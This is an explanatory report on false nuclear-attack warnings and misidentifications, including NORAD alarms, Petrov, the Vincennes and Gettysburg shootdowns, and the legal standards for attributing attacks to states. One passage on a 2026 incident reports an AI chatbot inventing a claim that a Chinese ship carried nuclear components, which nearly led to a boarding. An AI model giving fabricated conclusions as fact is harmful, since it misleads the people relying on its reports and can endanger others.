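The computers were supposed to calculate where each missile would land, but they predicted no impact points. Staff at NORAD and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, therefore treated the alarm as false. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* adds that Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York at the United Nations, which made an attack that day very unlikely. Neither official history mentions this exchange in its account of the alarm.

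The histories also don't record how long the decision took. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, written soon afterwards, describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. Official historians had some reason to make the response sound calm, and a news magazine had some reason to make it sound exciting.

The radar had detected the rising moon. The radar's pulses took 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, about 80 times as long as an echo takes from the edge of the radar's intended range. If a radar sends new pulses before an old echo returns, it can match the echo to the wrong pulse and place the object much too close. The moon took 20 minutes to rise from the lower of the station's two fans of radar beams to the upper one, far longer than a missile would have taken.

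Thule did not yet have the tracking radar that was meant to reduce false alarms, because the Air Force had cut the original plans to save money. Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but then passing vehicles and test equipment set off alarms, and later satellites and their fragments did too. The satellites were harder to dismiss because they crossed both radar fans, as a missile would.

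### NORAD, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a reserve command post in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack on US nuclear forces and command centers. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* mentions no stated level of confidence in the warning. The pattern was convincing because the data came from a simulation of such an attack.

Senior officers at the three command posts held a threat assessment conference. They examined the raw data from the infrared satellites and checked with the radar stations, and neither had detected an attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), it took six minutes to learn that the satellites did not confirm the warning. By the time the alarm was over, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

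NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart six weeks after the incident that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes the declassified message recording this briefing. The officers were describing their own performance and may have remembered more confidence than they had at the time.

The phone call in that title comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official. Gates wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, he learned that other warning systems had reported no launches. The Archive dates the call to November 9, but Forden places that day's alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The hour would better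 fit the next serious alarm, in June 1980, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to 1979. Because his account is second-hand, it is weak evidence for the timing or the exact numbers.

The declassified records describe software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and its output was "inexplicably transferred" to the live warning display. In March 1980, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused this. The usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, is also too simple. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused the money.

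### NORAD, June 1980

In the early hours of June 3, 1980, the screens at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then 200. NORAD's computers routinely sent the other command posts messages containing the number of missiles detected, normally "000". A fault had replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The totals kept changing and sometimes differed between command posts. At one point, a display showed that all the land-based missiles had landed.

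The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. Their readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's totals, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning, according to a declassified account held by the National Security Archive. NORAD formally assessed that the country was not under attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the June alarms for the Senate in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They stressed that discovering that there was no attack took only a few minutes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*. But staff were still dealing with the conference 32 minutes after the first false display.

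Precautions continued after the officers had rejected the warning. SAC bomber crews had started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and raise one of their own, starting a chain reaction, a US defense official would not rule it out.

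On June 6, almost identical false data appeared. This time, officers handled it without calling a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), though some SAC crews started their engines again.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent computer chip and the poor design of the messages. The Senate report describes the June 6 alarm as the result of NORAD's attempt to reproduce the fault. But in July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again, so the chip is the most probable cause but remains unproven. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) records that after June 6 NORAD's computer system was no longer the main source of warning data for the other command centers.

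### Serpukhov-15, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning center at Serpukhov-15, near Moscow, received a report of a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes, the reported total had risen to five. The console displayed a "3", its highest reliability level, according to Chatham House, a British research institute.

The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, distrusted this rating because he thought the system could not technically give the highest reliability in those conditions. He based that judgement on his experience as an engineer who had spent several weeks removing errors from the main computer.

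Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Chatham House reports that data from other satellites matched the warning, but satellites of the same design could share an error. Operators could also check the sensor images. Podvig writes that this visual check did not confirm a launch, while Chatham House says poor weather prevented visual verification. Seeing no missiles would have been good evidence of a false alarm if the operators had a clear view, but almost no evidence if they couldn't see.

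Petrov gave other reasons for doubt. He thought that an attack without warning was unlikely even in a tense year, and that the United States would not begin a war with only five missiles. The satellite system had entered service nine months earlier, and there had been false alarms before. He reported that the warning was false, although he later put the odds at "50/50".

A military commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting. The satellites were aimed at the edge of the Earth so that missiles would stand out against black space and clouds would reflect less light towards the sensors. That night, the sun, a satellite and the US missile fields lined up in a way that made sunlight reflected off high clouds unusually strong.

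### Petrov's importance

In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by refusing to pass on the warning. Forden quotes him as saying he refused to send it to his superiors. But Podvig thinks the first alarm went automatically through the whole chain of command to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. If so, his superiors knew about the alarm and could have reached their own conclusion.

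Podvig argues that they would probably have recognized it as false anyway. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on this one. Even if leaders had believed it, the most they could have done at that stage was issue the preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one. Podvig concludes that the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated".

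Chatham House says the incident could very easily have led to a retaliatory nuclear attack, but it also accepts that Soviet forces probably did not plan to launch on warning alone, which makes that outcome much less likely. Podvig's argument about procedure is stronger.

His argument about what other officers would have thought is less certain. He acknowledges that documents on Soviet incidents are almost nonexistent and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. With so few records, the lack of evidence that the General Staff took the alarm seriously is only weak evidence that it did not. The General Staff would also have had a stronger reason to believe the alarm if the satellite center had reported a confirmed attack. Petrov's judgement probably made a dangerous step less likely, but it was not the last barrier to nuclear war.

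### Norway, January 1995

On the morning of January 25, 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar near Olenegorsk detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. The alarm's level of confidence, if it had one, is not known. Forden writes that the rocket's flight resembled that of a US submarine-launched missile sent to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

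The rocket was flying toward the North Pole and away from Russia. Russian satellites were watching the US missile fields, and Forden is fairly confident that they showed no massive attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site.

It is unclear who rejected the warning. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget, the portable terminal that connects Russian leaders during an alarm. Forden accepts this and writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig doubts that the terminal was active. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that it was, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

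On the day of the launch, the Interfax news agency, citing a defense ministry source, wrongly reported that Russian missile defenses had shot down the rocket. Russia had no such defenses in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

The dispute matters because the case is evidence of how leaders respond to a false alarm only if Yeltsin received the warning while the rocket was in flight. If he didn't, Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the chance that leaders would launch goes back from 33 to 50 percent.

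### Why the warnings failed to convince

Officers had three main reasons for doubt, but they did not have all of them every time.

| Warning | Implausible pattern | Another source that disagreed | Reason to distrust the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | No predicted impact points | None in the official histories | In operation for only days |
| November 1979 | None; the simulated attack was realistic | Satellites and radars | Testing on the live computer |
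| June 1980 | Totals kept changing | Satellites and radars | The false alarm seven months earlier |
| September 1983 | Only five missiles | Possibly the visual check | New system with earlier failures |
| January 1995 | One rocket, flying away from Russia | Probably the satellites | None known; the radar worked properly |

The most useful check depended on where the fault was. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors were working normally, so officers could check the computers' reports against the sensor data. That would not have helped in 1960 or 1983, when the sensors had detected something real and the system misinterpreted it. In those cases, officers had to ask whether a real attack would look like the one reported.

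The officers' judgments depended on their assumptions about the enemy. Petrov expected any real attack to be massive, so five missiles seemed too few. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the same sunlight had produced hundreds of false missiles. In 1995, a single rocket was alarming because one missile could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

Distrust of the warning system was especially common in the Soviet Union. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and an alarm showing a missile attack from China reached the General Staff. Officers canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system treated calibration data showing the path of a US missile as a real attack. Podvig says this poor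 record helped reduce the danger, because operators tended to interpret ambiguous signals as faults.

### Learning from alarms that did not start a war

After the 1980 alarms, Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. A later article on Warrior Maven, a defense website, similarly calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, citing Hart and Goldwater's finding that NORAD had never convened a missile attack conference, the level above a threat assessment conference.

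According to the Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan drew the opposite lesson, arguing that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes for organizational failures. If the same alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, officers might have launched bombers or done something worse. The missing conferences show that the 1980 alarms were several steps from a launch order, but not how many of those steps would have remained in a crisis.

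The absence of a nuclear war also cannot show that the risk was small. If each of five serious false alarms had a 10 percent chance of starting a war, there would still be a 59 percent chance of getting through all five without one. If the alarms carried no risk, that chance would be 100 percent, which is only 1.7 times as high.

Survivorship bias may weaken the evidence further. If any of these wars would have killed everyone who might have studied it, historians would always find a peaceful record, however dangerous the alarms had been. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the record would provide no evidence about the risk. A nuclear war would probably have left survivors, so the record provides some evidence, though it is weak.

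The publicly known incidents are also a selected sample. People who correctly rejected a warning have more reason to talk about it than people who believed one for a few minutes. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis remained virtually unknown for many years, and the public first heard of Petrov's alarm in the 1990s.

In a less famous Soviet case from the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 missile-force command centers an order to go on combat alert. One division put its unit on alert, but all the other centers recognized the mistake. The case shows that a safeguard can fail at one site even when it works at nearly all the others. The proportion that recognized the mistake might not be the same for a missile alarm, because this was an order to raise readiness, not a warning of attack.

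### The untested half of the judgement

All five warnings were false, so they cannot show whether the people who rejected them would have recognized a real attack.

Some of the officers' methods were better than dismissing every alarm. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked sensors that could have confirmed an attack. Those sensors detected real launches. According to Forden, US satellites registered every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. An earlier US radio system reported 198 of 210 Soviet test launches in 1966 and 1967, or about 94 percent, so the lack of a report from that system alone would not have ruled out a launch. The lack of detections from both satellites and radars was much stronger evidence against an attack when several hundred missiles were supposedly in flight.

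Petrov's reasoning was less useful for distinguishing a false alarm from a small real attack. If he believed at the time that the odds were even, "false alarm" also misrepresented his opinion. A 50 percent chance of attack would have justified moving leaders to safety and most other reversible precautions, but his report gave his superiors no reason to take any. We admire his decision partly because we know the alarm was false.

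Officers may also become less likely to doubt warnings as the systems improve. Officers who have seen many faults have practice in looking for them, and research on automation bias suggests that people check less when a machine is nearly always right. Some extra trust in a better system is justified, but officers can easily trust it too much. In the quiet year of the running example, a system with one false alarm a century would still produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Most officers would never see an alarm of either kind during their careers, so an officer who had to reject a false one would probably have no earlier alarm to compare it with.

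They might also have less to check it against. In 1980, the sensor readings were on the same board as the computer's false totals, and the main reason for doubt was that the sensors had detected nothing. The sergeant in the 2028 story can no longer see the raw data, so if his software made a similar mistake, he would have to call the sensor stations within his two minutes or judge the warning by its pattern alone.

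## Wrong identifications that forces acted on

None of the five missile warnings led anyone to fire a weapon. In four other cases, two of them in 2026, US forces acted on a wrong identification. These cases involved no warning of nuclear attack, but the people in charge, like the sergeant in the 2028 story, had to decide what something was from information that a machine had collected or interpreted.

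### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew, thinking the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter, shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's main combat system, Aegis, had tracked the plane correctly. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show that the plane climbed steadily to more than 12,000 feet, stayed in its assigned air corridor and sent only the type of identification code that airliners use. But in the last half minute before deciding to fire, the captain heard that the plane was descending.

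The wrong identification began with a separate device, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and displays the code that comes back. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, but the area from which the device collected replies did not follow the plane, and he left that area near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The device then displayed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

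The operator announced a "possible F-14" over the ship's internal circuit. Another crew member labeled the plane "F-14" on the large screen that the captain, William Rogers, was using. The officer advising Rogers on air threats then reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to the admiral in charge of US forces in the Gulf, who had no usable data link to check the claim. The admiral agreed that Rogers could fire if the plane kept coming, but told him to warn it first. Within about a minute, the crew had dropped the word "possible." Another officer called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the crew went on treating the plane as an F-14.

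Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the battle with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other gun threw books and equipment off the consoles. He had planned to fire when the plane was 20 nautical miles away but held off, partly because it was giving off no fighter radar signals. The ship launched its missiles when the plane was about ten miles away.

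The large screen could not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. When the plane was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was losing altitude. The air-threat adviser passed this on to Rogers without looking at the readout directly in front of him. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues. Three other crew members also believed the plane was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the investigation that they may not have reached this conclusion independently.

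Nobody has fully explained the error. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit the data to what they expect. Fogarty thought the petty officer might also have confused the figures for range and altitude.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) gives another explanation. The ship's computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots, but by then the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman.

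Fogarty found no sign that the computer had confused the two tracks, but a person may still have looked up the old track number. His timeline shows that an operator briefly called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. This fits Cox's explanation but does not prove it.

The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, had correctly judged that the plane was an airliner, because it was climbing and gave off no fighter signals. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had better information. His trust in the Aegis system thus deprived the Vincennes of an independent opinion that the system's own data would have supported.

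The false altitude persisted in reports after the engagement. The ship reported that day that the plane had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. Crowe initially told the public that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

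### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The crew of another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, made nearly the opposite mistake on the night of December 21–22, 2024. The ship's identification equipment was faulty, but the crew believed it was working. After hours of drone and missile attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces in the Red Sea, they mistook two US F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship missiles and fired at them.

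The two people in the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it, and both survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The news agency AP reports that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact. In testimony quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the jet's crew said they saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed them.

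The ship's system had labeled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They also believed that two sources of identification were working properly: the equipment that queries aircraft for a code, and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

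A new shift had taken over as the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the fault in the query equipment. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. A Navy officer told reporters that the underlying software problem affected other ships too, so a second cruiser might not have provided an independent check.

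Other sensors were also of limited use. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Investigators still concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, including "multiple data points" showing that the aircraft were friendly. The crew could have asked the carrier which jets were still in the air, or checked whether the identification equipment was working.

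Both shots came within about a minute. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and a military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly markings on what the crew had identified as a missile. Yet the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose reports that investigators found the strike group's admiral should have prevented the second shot.

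U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge a wrong judgement firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and its crew did not help plan that day's strikes on Yemen. The crew therefore knew less than it should have about which aircraft to expect back and when.

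### The Chinese cargo ship, spring 2026

Equipment failed to provide information in the Gettysburg case, whereas an AI chatbot made information up in the spring of 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

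*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, gives a fuller account based on the same CNN reporting, which relied on four unnamed sources. An intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo included the components. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to format the conclusion as an official report, and sent it to superiors.

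| Who had the claim | What they had to go on | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Classified and public data about the ship | Produced a false conclusion |
| Analyst | The chatbot's answer | Turned it into a formal report |
| Commanders | A report formatted like any other | Ordered preparations to board the ship |
| Aircrews and boarding teams | The commanders' orders | Took off or got ready to board |

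The wrong claim could pass along this chain without anyone lying about how certain it was, because each person only had to assume that the one before had checked it.

Imaginary figures show how much more certain the claim could seem by the time it reaches a commander. Suppose that one cargo ship in 10,000 in the region carries nuclear weapons components, and that the chatbot always recognizes such a ship but also wrongly reports components on one in 1,000 of the other ships. Over 10,000 ships, it would make one true claim and about ten false ones, so each claim would have about a 9 percent chance of being true. A commander who knows from experience that 95 percent of formal intelligence reports are accurate might give the claim a 95 percent chance because it now looks like one of those reports, even though no new evidence has arrived.

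US analysts have official terms for likelihood and confidence, but using them would not necessarily have helped. An analyst who believed the chatbot could honestly have written that the ship was "almost certainly" carrying the components. Somebody had to know that the conclusion came from a chatbot and that the underlying data did not support it in order to lower that estimate.

Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. A cargo ship cannot get far in an hour, so commanders probably had much more time to check than Rogers did. The sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before and the US military had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

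### Minab, February 2026

At the start of the same war, in late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. The United States had earlier classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, and nobody caught the mistake in time. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The available accounts of the cause come from press reports.

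The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes the most detailed of these, from the Los Angeles Times. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official database the US military uses to develop its targets, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

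People reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old. Reviews that rely on the same old images will all miss any later change, so they are not independent checks. US forces also have an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it here.

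The role of AI is unclear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Palantir's Maven targeting system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but this does not establish that the school was one of them. According to the Los Angeles Times, the two central failures investigators found were the missed note and the lack of a connection between the systems.

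The outdated entry could have caused the strike without any AI, because a human planner using the same database would also have seen a naval facility. AI may still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. Spending an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take about 42 people working around the clock for a day. Planners had reviewed targets before the war, so they did not have to do all of this checking on the first day, but it is harder to spend an hour on each target when targets arrive faster.

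Software could also have helped find the error. Some targeting specialists told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to check.

### Where the errors arose

In each of the four cases, the person who gave the order received a category, such as "F-14", or a plain statement of fact. There is no sign that any of them received a stated probability.

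| Case | What the equipment or data got wrong | What people got wrong | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A secondary device linked a military code to the airliner; the main system was right | They reported a climbing plane as descending | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Gettysburg | Faulty equipment did not identify the jets as friendly | They believed the equipment worked and all jets had landed | Probably minutes |
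| Chinese ship | A chatbot invented the cargo | An analyst passed the claim on without catching the error | Probably hours or longer |
| Minab | The target database was out of date | Nobody corrected the entry | Years |

Time pressure explains only some of these errors. The Vincennes crew had very little time, and laboratory experiments suggest that people check less when they are in a hurry. But the Minab entry had been wrong for years, and a few more minutes on the day of the strike would have helped only if someone had used them to check newer information.

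A real threat also seemed more likely beforehand in these cases than in most of the false missile warnings. Most of those warnings came in peacetime, when officers had good reason to expect an error, while the two cruisers were in the middle of fighting. In the month before the Vincennes incident, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. An officer who based a prior on those figures would have expected the next suspicious aircraft to be military. But more than 1,700 commercial flights a week passed through a single regional control center, so a prior based on all air traffic would have favored an airliner.

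### What a correct probability would have changed

How much a correct probability would have helped Rogers depends on how much weight altitude deserved. Suppose the other evidence made it 50 percent likely that the plane was attacking, and that a descent was ten times as likely in an attacker as in an airliner that had just taken off. A report of a descent would raise the probability of an attack from 50 to 91 percent. If a climb was ten times as likely in the airliner, a correct report that the plane was climbing would lower the probability from 50 to 9 percent.

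Crowe thought altitude mattered much less than this. He said that even at 13,000 feet the plane was low enough to attack within the remaining nine miles, and he doubted that the false report had been decisive. With a ratio of two instead of ten, the probability would be 67 percent after a report of a descent and 33 percent after a report of a climb. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

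The outcome also depends on the captain's threshold for firing. A captain who would fire at anything above 20 percent, because he might otherwise lose his ship, would still have fired at 33 percent but not at 9 percent. A correct probability therefore might or might not have saved the airliner.

For the Gettysburg, the main question was what the lack of a friendly signal meant. If the identification equipment was broken, the missing signal was no evidence at all, just as radio silence was no evidence in the Pearl Harbor model if the listening stations were not working. Suppose an unidentified contact has a 10 percent chance of being a missile, and working equipment identifies 99 percent of friendly jets. If no friendly signal appears, the chance of a missile depends on how likely the equipment is to be broken.

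| Chance that the equipment is broken | Chance that the contact is a missile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even a small doubt about the equipment makes a large difference. But a program that had no data on the fault would have displayed 92 percent, and the crew might have fired with more confidence. A correct probability had to account for the condition of the equipment, which the people on watch did not know.

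A correct figure would probably have helped most in the case of the Chinese ship. With a 9 percent chance that the claim was true, commanders would have had good reason to follow the ship and examine the manifest. Boarding it at once would have made sense only if letting a real shipment through was more than ten times as bad as wrongly boarding a Chinese vessel and there was no time to check first.

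At Minab, the usefulness of a stated probability would have depended on what it measured. If 2 percent of military buildings change use each year, an entry that nobody has updated for seven years has about a 13 percent chance of being wrong. That should be enough to make a planner ask for a new image, and the analyst's note would have raised the chance much further. But software could also have matched the building to an entry in the target database correctly and with 99 percent confidence, and the planner could not have learned from that figure whether the building was now a school.

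## Who is held responsible

Somebody must answer for an explosion or a missile launch. If a government reacts, somebody must also answer for that decision, possibly a different person or a different state. When the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 in 1988, the airliner had done nothing wrong, so only the decision to fire was in question. The US government later paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability, and the Navy punished nobody.

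### When an act counts as a state's own

Lawyers use "attribution" more narrowly than intelligence analysts do, to mean that the law treats a person's conduct as the state's. The main rules are in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts generally accept the central ones as binding custom. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

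The conduct of soldiers and officials is attributable to their state even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. If a missile crew launched without orders, the launch would count as an act of the state even if its leaders had forbidden it. A thief's use of a stolen weapon would not count as one unless the state had directed or controlled the thief or later adopted the act as its own.

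| Explanation | Is it an act of the state that owned the weapon? |
|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Yes |
| Inadvertent attack | Yes, although its leaders believed they were defending the country |
| Unauthorized use by its own crew | Yes, if the crew acted in an official capacity |
| Unauthorized use by thieves | Usually not, but the state may be responsible for guarding the weapon badly |
| Accidental detonation | What its staff did with the weapon is; whether they broke international law depends on the obligation |
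| Deception using another state's weapon | No, it is an act of the deceiver |

Paying for an armed group does not make a state responsible for everything the group does. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for mining Nicaraguan harbors. But it did not attribute all the acts of the contras, the rebels whom Washington financed and equipped, to the United States, because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in question. By that standard, evidence that a government had once funded a terrorist group would not be enough to attribute the group's nuclear bombing to that government.

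### Whether an accident is an excuse

A state cannot escape responsibility just by showing that it meant no harm. According to the International Law Commission, intention matters only if the obligation requires it. The Commission's articles on state responsibility excuse a state in cases of force majeure, when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The excuse does not apply if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation or if the state accepted the risk of it.

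India could hardly have used this excuse for the missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022, because its own inquiry found that officers had not followed procedure. A government whose well-maintained weapons depot exploded after an earthquake would have a better case, but its neighbors could still argue that a state accepts the risk of accidents when it decides to keep nuclear weapons.

Some treaties make a state liable for damage whether or not it was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, relying partly on one such treaty, which covers damage that a state's space objects do on the ground. The Soviet Union paid three million.

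A state harmed by another state's accident may therefore be owed compensation. The accident alone does not entitle it to strike back, because the right of self-defense depends on an armed attack.

### Proof before using force

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines there. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, helped Yugoslavia lay them, or at least known about them.

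The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) rejected Britain's first two arguments. A witness had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions, but nobody had seen the ships lay them. The judges wrote that such a grave charge against a state required "a degree of certainty" that Britain had not reached.

Britain proved that Albania had known about the mines. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and whoever laid the mines would have needed at least two hours and come within about 500 meters of the shore. Court-appointed experts sent out a blacked-out boat on a moonless night and found that people on the coast could see and hear it. The judges accepted such indirect evidence only if it left "no room for reasonable doubt". They held Albania responsible because it had known of the danger and warned nobody, though it is still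 unknown who laid the mines.

The judges also said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. But control of the territory does not by itself prove that the state knew about the act, nor does it shift the burden of proof. A government that discovered the theft of a nuclear weapon and kept quiet would be in a position much like Albania's.

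The Oil Platforms case was about how much a state must prove if it has already used force. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag. Three days later, US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. They attacked others in April 1988, after the US warship Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine. Iran denied responsibility and suggested that Iraq had fired the missile and might have laid the mine.

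The International Court of Justice (2003) required the United States to prove that Iran had fired the missile. If the evidence was insufficient, the claim of self-defense failed, even if nobody could show that Iraq had fired it. The court did not ask which country was more likely to have done so.

The evidence about the missile had several weaknesses. The United States had recovered no fragments of it and relied on fragments from similar attacks. The satellite pictures of the supposed launch sites were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer testified about the missile's direction ten years after the event, and the Arabic version of his statement did not mention the direction. The United States also cited shipping organizations and publications that had blamed Iran, but the judges did not know what those reports were based on. They repeated a warning from the Nicaragua judgment that many reports may come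 from one source, in which case they are worth no more as evidence than that source.

The judges also considered intention. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at that particular tanker. Nobody had established that the mine that struck another US-flagged ship was laid with the "specific intention" of harming that ship or other US vessels. If courts applied this reasoning to a nuclear explosion, a government claiming self-defense would have to show more than where the weapon came from. Lawyers dispute whether the test is right. One objection is that a state that scatters mines in a shipping lane may not care whose ship it sinks, yet does its victims the same harm.

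The court ruled 14 to two that the US could not justify its attacks as measures to protect essential security interests under a 1955 treaty with Iran. It also rejected Iran's claim that the attacks had violated the treaty's guarantee of free commerce.

### Standards of proof and probabilities

The International Court of Justice never stated how strong the evidence had to be. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, Rosalyn Higgins, one of its judges, asks what criteria the court used to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Mines found near the Samuel B. Roberts carried Iranian serial numbers, and the court called such evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" without explaining what would have been conclusive. Higgins finds general agreement only that graver charges need stronger evidence.

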